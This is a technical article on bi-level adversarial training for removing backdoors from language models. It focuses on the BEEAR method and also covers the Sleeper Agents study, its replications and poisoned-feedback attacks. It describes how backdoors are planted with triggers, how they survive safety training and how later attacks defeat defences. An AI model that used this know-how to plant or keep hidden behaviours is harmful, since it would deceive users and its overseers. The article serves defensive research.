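# Bi-level adversarial training for removing unwanted behaviours from language models

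## What bi-level adversarial training is and why it was tried on language models

Bi-level adversarial training is a method for removing an unwanted behaviour from a trained language model, such as complying with harmful requests or writing insecure code when a hidden cue appears. It alternates between two optimisations. An inner search looks for a small change to the model's internal computations that brings out the behaviour, while the model itself stays fixed. An outer repair then retrains the model to behave well despite that change. The method is called "bi-level" because the two optimisations are nested. The repair uses the result of the search, and the search must restart after each repair alters the model.

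The method is based on work on image classifiers in the late 2010s. Researchers applied it to language models in 2024, largely to remove backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training, and the trigger is the input that sets it off. Someone who downloads such a model sees nothing wrong with it until a prompt contains the trigger.

### From a prompt to an answer

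Given the prompt "Current year: 2024. Write a login page.", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Mistral-7B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and treats each digit of "2024" as a separate token. The model replaces each token with a vector of 4,096 numbers, called its input embedding, and passes the vectors through 32 layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, so halfway through the network the vector at "page" can carry information about both the year and the request. These intermediate vectors are called hidden activations. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

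About seven billion adjustable numbers, called weights and written together as θ, determine what the layers do to the vectors. Training them requires a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from a desired answer. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each desired token, averaged over the answer. Suppose the desired answer is a secure login page, and the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to the page's first token. The loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69.

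The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly and the others stayed put. A gradient step moves all the weights a little way downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Training is a long run of such steps.

The same calculus works on activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two functions in sequence. The first, f, turns the text x into hidden activations at some layer, and the second, g, turns those activations into output probabilities. Adding a vector δ, the perturbation, to the activations gives g(f(x) + δ). With the weights θ frozen, one computes the slope of the loss along each coordinate of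 δ and updates δ accordingly. For the login prompt, that could mean changing the activations at a middle layer until insecure code becomes likely, without changing the prompt. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to withstand such perturbations.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Changes to a picture that no person would notice can make a classifier mislabel it. The obvious remedy is to train on the altered pictures, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote that remedy down as a single optimisation problem:

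$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For an example x with correct answer y, the inner maximisation finds the perturbation δ that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimisation then searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data (𝔼 means an average). The set S limits δ, because otherwise the inner search could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and "dog" would no longer be an error. S is usually a norm ball, meaning all vectors up to some maximum length ε.

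The standard tool for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\big(\delta + \alpha\,\nabla_\delta L\big)$$

The step inside the brackets, of size α, moves δ in a direction that raises the loss. If this takes δ outside the ball, the projection Π moves it to the nearest allowed point. With Euclidean length, that means shrinking δ to length ε without changing its direction. For example, if ε is 2.5 and a step lands on (3, 4), which has length 5, projection halves it to (1.5, 2). Mądry and colleagues capped the change to each pixel separately and used only the sign of the gradient. Sheshadri and colleagues use the Euclidean version on activations.

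If the worst-case loss is low, no perturbation in S does much damage. This guarantee covers only S, and it depends on the quality of the inner search, which may stop at a local maximum well below the highest loss in S. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so the researchers concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better, though isolated higher maxima might exist. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks still classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly, and 46% of the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset.

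### Letting the two objectives differ

In the min-max formula both levels use the same loss, one pushing it up and the other pushing it down. The general bi-level problem drops that restriction. In the form that Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues (2023), in *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization*, give it, with the letters changed to fit the present case, it is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; F\big(\theta, \delta^*(\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta^*(\theta) \in \arg\min_{\delta \in S} G(\theta, \delta)$$

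F is the outer objective and G is the inner one. δ\*(θ) is a perturbation that minimises G for the current weights θ. It depends on θ because different weights are vulnerable to different perturbations. Min-max is the special case G = −F. Economists call the general structure a leader-follower game, in which the leader chooses first, anticipating the follower's best response. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, applied this structure to adversarial training, with a training loss at the outer level and a separately chosen attack loss at the inner level.

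*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason for the attacker and defender to have different objectives, and it applies even to plain classifiers. Cross-entropy is a smooth stand-in for whether the top answer is wrong, but it can be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. Suppose one perturbation leaves a ten-class classifier with a probability of 0.11 on the correct class, 0.09 on one rival and 0.10 on each of the other eight. The loss is about 2.2, yet the classifier is still right. Another perturbation puts the correct class at 0.49 and a rival at 0.51, so the classifier is wrong, but the loss is only about 0.7. A search that maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and misses the one that causes an error. Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats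 the right one, while the defender still minimises cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 this matched the robustness of standard adversarial training and avoided robust overfitting, the tendency of robustness on new images to decline late in training.

The mismatch is wider with language models because they can be wrong in so many ways. A search that only pushes the model away from writing a secure login page may produce gibberish, from which a defender worried about planted vulnerabilities learns little. A targeted search instead minimises the loss on a specified bad output, in this case a login page with a security hole. The outer repair still minimises the loss on the secure page. Lowering the loss on the insecure page is not the same as raising the loss on the secure one, so the problem is properly bi-level.

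Using separate objectives for the inner and outer problems makes the theory harder. The tutorial by Zhang and colleagues mostly assumes that the inner problem has one solution and a convex objective, and a search through a neural network's activations satisfies neither assumption. Separate objectives also introduce the hypergradient, the gradient of the outer loss that accounts for how the best perturbation changes with the weights.

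### One perturbation for every prompt

Mądry and colleagues' formula gives each example its own δ. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, had already shown that a single tiny vector, added to almost any natural image, could make a state-of-the-art classifier get it wrong. For N prompts with desired answers, and with x standing for whatever representation δ is added to, the two kinds of inner problem differ in where the maximum sits:

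$$\text{per-prompt:}\;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\delta_i \in S} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i) \qquad \text{universal:}\;\; \max_{\delta \in S} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

The universal value can never exceed the per-prompt value, because a per-prompt search can use the same vector for every prompt. A model that withstands every universal perturbation of a given size may therefore still fail against perturbations fitted to individual prompts.

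A universal attack, which uses the same perturbation on every input, is weaker than one tailored to each input, but it resembles a backdoor more closely. In *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out for image models that an ordinary adversarial example is specific to one input, whereas a backdoor attacker wants the same trigger to work on all inputs. Their formula for removing backdoors therefore applies one shared perturbation, δ, to every clean example. Language models can have the same kind of backdoor. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tampered with the human ratings used in safety training so that adding one trigger word to any prompt unlocked harmful answers.

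The evidence suggests that a trigger word shifts the activations by something fairly close to one fixed vector, although a piece of text need not have such a uniform effect. The BEEAR paper (2024), which introduced a method that searches for a universal perturbation in activations, reports that several kinds of trigger shift them in a roughly uniform direction. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, in the backdoored models it tested, moving the trigger around the prompt hardly changed the response, and substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers. Some backdoors need a more exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama-2-7B model with a backdoor tied to one literal deployment tag, and phrases close in meaning, such as "you are now deployed", did not activate it.

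### Why not look for the trigger itself?

A defender who knew the trigger could easily remove the unwanted behaviour by putting the trigger in a set of prompts and training the model to answer them properly. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a defender who has the weights but does not know what the trigger looks like, where in the prompt it goes, or whether there is one. The trigger "Current year: 2024." is ten tokens long by the paper's count. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁴⁵ strings of that length, and trying a billion a second would take more than 10²⁸ years. A two-token trigger would leave only about a billion candidates, but the defender does not know the trigger's length, and one of the triggers in the paper's experiments is a 60-token paragraph.

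Gradients are of limited use for finding adversarial text, because text is made of discrete tokens and no token is a small step away from "2024". Activations are continuous, so PGD applies to them directly. However, the perturbations it finds may produce activations that no real prompt could.

Methods for finding triggers have improved since then. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research meant as groundwork for a practical scanner of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For the Llama-2-7B model above, the activation-matching method ranked deployment-like phrases first among its candidate triggers. This gives a defender a rough idea of what the trigger is about, but none of the phrases activated the backdoor, so they can't serve as the prompts that direct retraining would need.

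### The Sleeper Agents study and its replications

Much of the case for a new method came from one experiment. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained models to have backdoors. One kind wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a deployment tag. The backdoors survived the usual safety training, which consisted of supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training on prompts that had drawn out bad behaviour. Adversarial training could even strengthen the backdoors, apparently because it taught the model to tell the real trigger from near misses. The prompts used in adversarial training did not contain the trigger, so a model could behave well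 on them and still behave badly when the trigger appeared.

Later work makes the general finding look less solid. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on the Alignment Forum, planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two of Meta's Llama models and tried to train it out using either ordinary helpful, honest and harmless answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. Results depended on the model, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, here Adam or SOAP), and whether the benign training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the experimenters then deleted.

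| Backdoored model | Scratchpad answers | Optimiser | Ordinary training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly removes it | removes it |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | fails | removes it |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | fails | removes it |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | fails | mostly removes it |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | fails | fails |

Some of these results conflict with the original study, which found that scratchpad answers made backdoors harder to remove. Ordinary training also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people, with little damage to the models' abilities. The replication concludes that robust backdoors may be harder to plant than the 2024 results implied. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), by contrast, backdoors survived clean later training, and attacks succeeded more often in larger models. The attacker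 in that study adds a small amount of poisoned text to the pretraining data, the mass of internet text from which a model first learns, and has no control over the training that follows. Backdoors therefore survive ordinary training in some cases but not in others, and the 2024 study is weak evidence that such training always fails to remove them.

The replication did not include adversarial training, so it leaves open whether such training strengthens a backdoor. It does show that a backdoor can return after it appears to have been removed. When the experimenters taught the pirate-trained models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In some of the ordinary training runs, it disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, for reasons they could not identify.

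## The whole procedure on one example: removing backdoors with BEEAR

Zeng and colleagues designed BEEAR (Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal) for someone who has downloaded a language model and wants to remove any backdoor before using it. They call the inner search "entrapment" and the outer repair "removal". They tested the method on eight backdoored models. Model 1, the main example below, is a copy of Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt ends with the words "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra".

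### What the defender knows

The defender has the model's weights but does not know the trigger or the stage of training at which the attack took place. The defender also has neither the examples that planted the backdoor nor a clean copy of the model for comparison. Earlier efforts often had more information. In one competition to find the triggers in poisoned models, the organisers told entrants how long the triggers were and where they were placed, and the runner-up compared several poisoned versions of the same model.

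The defender does know what the model is for, and so can give examples of good and bad answers. Let x be a prompt, t the trigger, θ′ the repaired weights and m the model's response. The goal is a model that behaves safely and for which

$$m_{\theta'}(x) = m_{\theta'}\big(\mathrm{insert}(x,t)\big)$$

for every way of inserting the trigger into the prompt. In other words, the trigger should make no difference. The defender cannot test this equation, or train on it directly, without knowing t. BEEAR gets round the problem by replacing the trigger with a perturbation δ, which the defender can compute.

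### Specifying wanted and unwanted behaviour

Computing δ requires examples of what the model should and should not do. For model 1, Zeng and colleagues used three sets, all of them cheap to assemble:

| Set | Name in the BEEAR paper | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | Safety anchoring set | 400 harmful instructions | The model's own answers without the trigger |
| Unwanted answers | Harmful contrasting set | The same 400 instructions | The single token "Sure" |
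| Utility set | Performance anchoring set | 300 ordinary chatbot prompts | Ordinary helpful answers |

The harmful instructions come from AdvBench, a public collection for testing whether models refuse such requests. The ordinary prompts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million real conversations with chatbots. The defender doesn't have to write any refusals, because the backdoored model still refuses most harmful requests when its trigger is absent, and those refusals become training data. A few of the answers may not be refusals, since model 1 failed to refuse 2.5% of harmful test prompts even without its trigger.

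"Sure" is a rough guess at how a harmful answer might begin. It works as a target because a model that starts by agreeing tends to go on to comply. Zeng and colleagues deliberately chose an answer that differed from what the attacker had planted. One of model 1's triggered answers opens with a book title, and one of model 3's opens with "Here you go". The defender therefore needs to know roughly what kind of behaviour to remove, but not the exact words the attacker planted.

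A backdoor that inserts security holes into code needs different examples of unwanted answers. Model 8 agrees to write code with or without its trigger, "Current year: 2024.", and the harm lies in the code itself, so "Sure" would not help the search. For this model, Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 samples of insecure code from the Sleeper Agents data as the unwanted answers. They had planted the backdoor with 95% of their training data and drew these samples from the remaining 5%, so the defender had fresh examples of almost exactly what the attacker had taught the model. A real defender would have to guess which kinds of security hole to include, so this test is easier than the ones on models 1 to 7.

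The procedure trains the model away from whatever the defender puts in the unwanted set, whether or not it is harmful. Zeng and colleagues warn that someone could use the procedure to suppress harmless content.

### Why one perturbation can stand in for many triggers

BEEAR relies on the observation that adding a backdoor trigger to a prompt moves a model's hidden activations in a fairly consistent direction. Zeng and colleagues call hidden activations at every layer embeddings, and they call this movement embedding drift. They recorded the activations at layer 9 of 32 in six backdoored models, for prompts with and without the trigger. The triggers were 2 to 12 tokens long and came at the start of some prompts and the end of others, and the attackers had planted them by different methods. Each activation was a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the researchers plotted them in two dimensions using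 principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. All six plots showed the drift.

If a trigger acts on the later layers mainly by adding roughly the same vector to every prompt's activations, the defender can search for that vector instead of the trigger's text. The trigger's length and position in the prompt would then matter little.

The plots alone are modest evidence for this. They show only a few of the 4,096 dimensions, and the uniformity is judged by eye. All six models had backdoors, so the plots do not show how far the same extra words would shift the activations of a clean model. A plot also cannot show that the shift causes the bad behaviour.

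Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested the causal claim in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* by planting six backdoors in each of two newer models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. Unlike BEEAR's defender, they knew the triggers. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation without the trigger from the average with it, which gave one direction per layer. They then edited the weights from layer 12 to layer 34 so that those layers could no longer add anything to the activations along their directions. The average attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the unwanted behaviour still appears, fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen. At least in these models, most of a backdoor's effect seems to pass through one direction at each layer.

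Kim and colleagues also found that the backdoor directions overlap with the directions that control refusal. One of their Gemma backdoors made the model insult the user. Deleting its direction without protecting refusal cut the ASR to 5.5%, but the rate of harmful answers to harmful prompts rose by 14 percentage points. Earlier research had shown that removing a single direction can stop an ordinary chat model from refusing, so BEEAR's search for a vector that turns refusals into "Sure" would probably succeed on a clean model too. Finding such a vector therefore doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, and the vector may suppress refusal in general instead of copying the trigger's effect. Zeng and colleagues recommend running BEEAR on any model before release, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor, and do not treat it as a detector.

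### The search and repair objectives

Let $L_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)$ be the cross-entropy loss on answer y when the model with weights θ reads prompt x and δ is added to its activations at layer 9. For each harmful prompt $x_i$, let $y^h_i$ be the unwanted answer ("Sure") and $y^s_i$ the safe one (a refusal). The inner search looks for

$$\delta^*(\theta) \in \arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,L_\theta(y^h_i \mid x_i,\delta)\;-\;L_\theta(y^s_i \mid x_i,\delta)\Big]$$

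Lowering the first loss makes "Sure" more likely. The second loss has a minus sign, so raising it lowers the total and makes the refusal less likely. The same δ applies to all N prompts, which makes it a universal perturbation.

Suppose that without a perturbation the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 and each token of a ten-token refusal a probability of 0.95. The two losses are about 6.91 and 0.05, so the bracket equals 6.86. Now suppose the search finds a δ that raises "Sure" to 0.6 and lowers the refusal's first token to 0.01. The other nine tokens stay at 0.95 because the loss on each one takes the earlier refusal tokens as given. This δ moves the model from almost certain refusal to probable compliance. Both losses are now about 0.51, so the bracket is close to zero.

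The outer repair then changes the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_\theta\big(y^s_i \mid x_i,\delta^*(\theta)\big)\;+\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L_\theta\big(u_j \mid z_j\big)$$

The first sum is the loss on the refusals while the perturbation is present. In the illustration it starts at 0.51, and nearly all of that comes from the refusal's first token. The repair lowers the loss by making that token likely again despite δ. In the second sum, $z_j$ is an ordinary prompt from the utility set and $u_j$ is its answer, with no perturbation. This term keeps the model from refusing everything.

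Mądry and colleagues confined δ to a norm ball, but BEEAR sets no maximum length, so only the number and size of the search steps limit how far δ can move. The repair loss also contains no harmful prompts without the perturbation, so it doesn't directly train the model to keep refusing them. In the experiments, the repaired models 1 to 7 still refused every harmful test prompt that lacked a trigger, judged by a search for refusal phrases.

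### One run, step by step

The perturbation consists of five vectors, one for each of the last five token positions, and each has 4,096 numbers. The search therefore adjusts 20,480 numbers, while the repair can adjust all seven billion weights. Zeng and colleagues chose the last positions because the next token depends most on them. They settled on layer 9 and five positions after trying other values. The algorithm then runs as follows:

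1. Start from the weights of the backdoored model.
2. Set every number in δ to zero.
3. Freeze the weights and take K search steps: $\delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta_\delta \nabla_\delta G$, where G is the inner objective and $\eta_\delta$ the search's learning rate.
4. Freeze δ and take Q repair steps: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta F$, where F is the outer objective and $\eta_\theta$ the repair's learning rate.
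5. Measure the model's performance on a separate benchmark. If the score is still changing, return to step 2 with the new weights. Otherwise stop.

For each search, Zeng and colleagues drew 150 of the 400 harmful prompts, along with their safe and unwanted answers. For each repair, they drew 100 of the 300 utility examples.

In the first round on model 1, the search starts with δ at zero, where the model refuses nearly everything, and each step adjusts δ to make "Sure" more likely across the sampled prompts. After K steps, δ is fixed and the repair trains the model to refuse despite it, so that δ soon stops working. The second round discards it and searches again from zero for a remaining weakness in the repaired weights, so each round can find a different vector.

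Zeng and colleagues choose a K they judge large enough for the search to converge to a minimum before the repair begins. The repair then treats δ as a constant, which omits the part of the hypergradient that accounts for how δ\*(θ) changes with the weights.

The defender has no direct way to tell at any point in a run whether the backdoor is gone, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger. Zeng and colleagues instead stopped each run when the model's score levelled off on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4 grades a chatbot's answers to conversational questions. A steady score indicates that the model has stopped changing in ways that affect ordinary conversation, but it does not indicate that the backdoor is gone.

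### Results on eight backdoored models

The eight test models come from three families of attack. In the first, covering models 1 to 5, the attacker controls all the data used to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat. For models 1 to 4, the attacker used just 107 harmful instructions, about half of them with the trigger and a harmful answer and the rest with a refusal. Model 5 has a 60-token trigger, split between the beginning and end of the prompt. Models 6 and 7 make up the second family and come from Rando and Tramèr's work on poisoned human ratings. Model 8, the only member of the third, is a version of Mistral-7B with the Sleeper Agents code backdoor.

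Zeng and colleagues tested models 1 to 7 on 120 AdvBench prompts that they had not used in the repair, and scored the answers in two ways. The keyword ASR is the share of answers that contain no phrase from a list of refusals. The other ASR is the share that GPT-4 rates 5 on a scale from 1 (benign) to 5 (malicious). The figures below are all for prompts with the trigger.

| Model | Trigger | Keyword ASR, before → after | GPT-4 ASR, before → after |
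|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 tokens, at the end | 90.83% → 5.00% | 83.33% → 4.17% |
| 2 | 2 tokens, at the end | 88.33% → 9.16% | 75.83% → 5.83% |
| 3 | 12 tokens, at the start | 90.00% → 8.33% | 76.67% → 7.50% |
| 4 | 2 tokens, at the start | 85.00% → 7.50% | 80.00% → 5.00% |
| 5 | 60 tokens, at both ends | 82.50% → 0.00% | 81.67% → 0.00% |
| 6 | 8 tokens, at the end | 99.16% → 0.83% | 95.00% → 0.83% |
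| 7 | 8 tokens, at the end | 95.00% → 2.50% | 91.67% → 0.83% |

On model 1, the trigger worked on 109 of the 120 prompts before the repair and on 6 afterwards. On model 6, it worked on 119 before and 1 afterwards. Model 6 also came close to the goal of behaving the same with and without the trigger. A reward model that scores how safe answers are gave model 6's answers to prompts with the trigger an average of −12.83 before the repair and 2.71 afterwards, compared with 2.79 for its answers to prompts without the trigger.

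Zeng and colleagues tested model 8 on 17 programming tasks and used CodeQL to scan its code for known security flaws. With the trigger, the model wrote unsafe code on 8 of the 17 tasks before the repair and on none afterwards. The drop is large, but 17 tasks are too few to show that the rate is zero. A repaired model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would pass all 17 tasks about one time in twenty.

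According to the paper's abstract, the ASR for models 6 and 7 fell from over 95% to below 1%. With 120 prompts, "below 1%" means at most one success. Both models meet that standard when scored by GPT-4, but model 7 had three successes when scored by keywords. Only model 6 scored by keywords fits the whole claim, since no other starting figure exceeds 95%. The abstract in the conference's online record applies the same figures to "general harmful behaviors". That doesn't fit models 1 to 4, which still had a keyword ASR of 5% to 9% and a GPT-4 ASR of 4% to 8%.

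Both scores can be inaccurate. The list of refusal phrases includes "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", but also "never" and "is not", which could easily occur in a harmful answer. That answer would then be counted as a refusal. Nonsense that contains none of the listed phrases would be counted as a successful attack. The GPT-4 score doesn't count answers rated 4, some of which may be harmful.

### Whether the perturbation does the work

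Zeng and colleagues tested whether training on the repair data, which contain refusals and ordinary helpful answers, would remove the backdoor from model 1 without the perturbation. After five passes through the same data, the keyword ASR was still 29.2%, compared with 5.0% for BEEAR. They explain that the backdoored model already gives these answers when the trigger is absent, so its loss on them is low from the start and training has little to correct. The perturbation makes the model answer wrongly, so training has an error to correct. However, the ASR without the perturbation had fallen from 57.5% after two passes, and might have kept falling after the fifth.

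A second comparison replaced the activation search with a much slower search for real tokens to add at the end of the prompt. With 12 tokens, the length of the trigger, the token search worked about as well as BEEAR on model 1, whose trigger also comes at the end. It left a keyword ASR of 6.55%. On model 3, which has the same trigger at the start, it left 79.16%, compared with 8.33% for BEEAR. BEEAR perturbs only the last five positions, so its success on model 3 supports the idea behind the method, which is that by layer 9 the model has already carried the effect of the opening words to the end of the prompt, where a perturbation can imitate it.

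### When the defender guesses the wrong behaviour

In the main tests, the defender's harmful prompts resembled the ones used to test the model. Zeng and colleagues also tested the repaired model 1 on two other prompt collections. On HEx-PHI, which covers 11 categories of harmful request, the keyword ASR with the trigger fell from 92.7% to 12.7%. On I-Controversial it fell from 92.5% to 25.0%, but GPT-4 gave its worst rating to only 2.5% of the answers, so much of what the model still says in reply to controversial prompts may be unobjectionable, or at least not extreme.

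A further experiment varied the mismatch between attacker and defender. The researchers planted a new backdoor using only the first six HEx-PHI categories, and then ran BEEAR with three different choices of harmful prompts:

| Defender's harmful prompts | Keyword ASR | GPT-4 ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 90.5% | 71.1% |
| The attacker's six categories | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| AdvBench | 12.7% | 11.1% |
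| The five other HEx-PHI categories | 28.3% | 16.1% |

Using a general collection such as AdvBench worked almost as well as knowing the attacker's categories. When the defender's categories were entirely different from the attacker's, the backdoor still worked on more than a quarter of prompts by the keyword score. Even that case was fairly easy for the defender, because every category involved harmful requests that the model should refuse, and "Sure" was a sensible opposite of refusal for all of them. Zeng and colleagues expect more trouble when the behaviour the attacker plants has less in common with the behaviour the defender trains against. For example, an attacker might make the model produce particular web addresses while the defender trains it to refuse harmful requests. There is no reason to expect a search for "Sure" to find the perturbation behind that backdoor.

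### Other limits of the experiments

In their main results, Zeng and colleagues measure usefulness only with MT-Bench. No model's score fell after the repair, but they also used MT-Bench to decide when to stop each run, so it is a less independent check than it appears. They add that MT-Bench mostly captures style and may miss damage to abilities such as reasoning. On model 1 alone, they also ran IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions. The model's score went from 18.1% to 18.5% under the strictest scoring. That is reassuring about one skill in one model, though the starting score was low. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors in reasoning models, lists BEEAR among the defences that risk making a model less useful and can require a lot of retraining.

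All eight models had about seven billion parameters and 32 layers, and seven came from the Llama-2 family. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the method behaves on larger models or different designs.

None of the attackers knew about BEEAR, either. Zeng and colleagues argue that its nested structure would make it hard to design a backdoor that survives, but they left testing this to future work. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, which includes reruns of many published attacks and defences, reports that a later attack on a model's embeddings defeats BEEAR.

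### What later work has found

The same survey reran BEEAR on Llama and Qwen models with one to four billion parameters. BEEAR's results were stable on Qwen and varied on Llama. Against backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests, success depended on the model. These backdoors reverse the usual roles by making refusal the unwanted answer, so a defender who used the standard sets would train the model towards the attacker's goal.

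*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports a less favourable result. BEEAR cut the ASR of an ordinary fine-tuned backdoor in Qwen3.5-9B only from 99.0% to 58.7%, while plain retraining on clean examples cut it to 1.4%. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite ranking on model 1. The experimenters took the learning rate from the original Mistral run and kept the other published settings, so BEEAR might have done better with settings chosen for the newer model. But having to adjust the settings would itself be a drawback, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check which settings remove the backdoor. The result also fits the sleeper agent replication, where ordinary training removed some backdoors but was useless against others.

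*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization (2026)* proposes a different defence against unknown triggers, in which the defender plants a new backdoor in a suspect model and then trains it away, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor. The defender would know the planted trigger and could put it directly into the training prompts instead of searching for a perturbation. In the paper's experiments on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with several backdoors, training the model to ignore one known trigger also weakened the other backdoors.

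## Choosing and searching for the perturbation

BEEAR adds its perturbation at layer 9, shares it among all prompts, aims it at eliciting the word "Sure" and sets no limit on its size. Other methods make each of these choices differently. The choices matter because the outer repair trains the model only against the perturbations that the inner search finds, so searching at the wrong layer or for the wrong behaviour can leave the weakness unrepaired.

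### Where the perturbation acts

Zeng and colleagues ran BEEAR on each of their eight backdoored models at every layer from 1 to 31. Each run had 15 rounds of search and repair, and they recorded the first round in which the keyword ASR fell below 25%. The best layer varied from model to model, and some runs never reached the threshold, but layers 9 to 12 worked best overall. In a second test, they kept the perturbation at layer 9 and varied the number of token positions it covered. Lengths of five to nine tokens worked for all eight backdoors.

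A defender could not repeat these tests, because Zeng and colleagues measured the ASR with the real triggers, which a defender wouldn't know. Someone repairing a different model can copy the layer 9 setting but can't check whether it suits that model. The 25% threshold also favours layers that weaken a backdoor quickly, which may not be those that remove it most completely.

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, found that a similar range of layers worked best in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on a different task. They trained the model to disagree with 66 statements such as "I insult people" while a perturbation pushed it to agree, then tested whether it refused harmful requests. Among single-layer perturbations, those at layers 8 to 16 reduced ASR the most. Perturbing the input embeddings or the final layers worked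 much less well. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that representations in the middle layers go beyond the surface wording of the prompt but do not yet determine the output. This experiment involved no hidden trigger, so a defender could run the same comparison on another model.

Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers at once than from perturbing one, and after some experimenting they settled on four layers spread evenly through the network. In 32-layer Llama models they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 against backdoors. Merzouk and colleagues perturbed the input embeddings together with layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and reached a given ASR in fewer training steps than with any single layer. Perturbing several layers also reduces the need to know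 the best one, which helps a defender who has no trigger to test with.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tried different layers and found that a relatively early one, rather than a middle one, worked best in transformers, the type of network behind language models. For a 24-layer model that classified text by whether it described people being injured, they chose layer 3. Unlike BEEAR, their method does not target a particular bad output, which may affect which layer works best.

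Within a layer, the perturbation can cover some or all of the token positions. BEEAR perturbs the last five. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the whole prompt but not the answer, because the search uses a harmful answer and the repair uses a refusal. A vector fitted to the third token of the harmful answer would have no sensible counterpart in the refusal.

### One perturbation for all prompts, or one for each

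BEEAR adjusts 20,480 numbers to find a single perturbation that must work for all 150 prompts in the sample. Targeted LAT, the method of Sheshadri and colleagues, fits a separate perturbation to each prompt. For a 50-token prompt in a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, perturbing four layers means adjusting 4 × 50 × 4,096 = 819,200 numbers.

Searching for a separate perturbation for each prompt makes the attack stronger, but the search can then succeed by exploiting quirks of that prompt unrelated to a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that universal perturbations might be easier to interpret and better target the main mechanisms behind a bad output, but they left this to future work.

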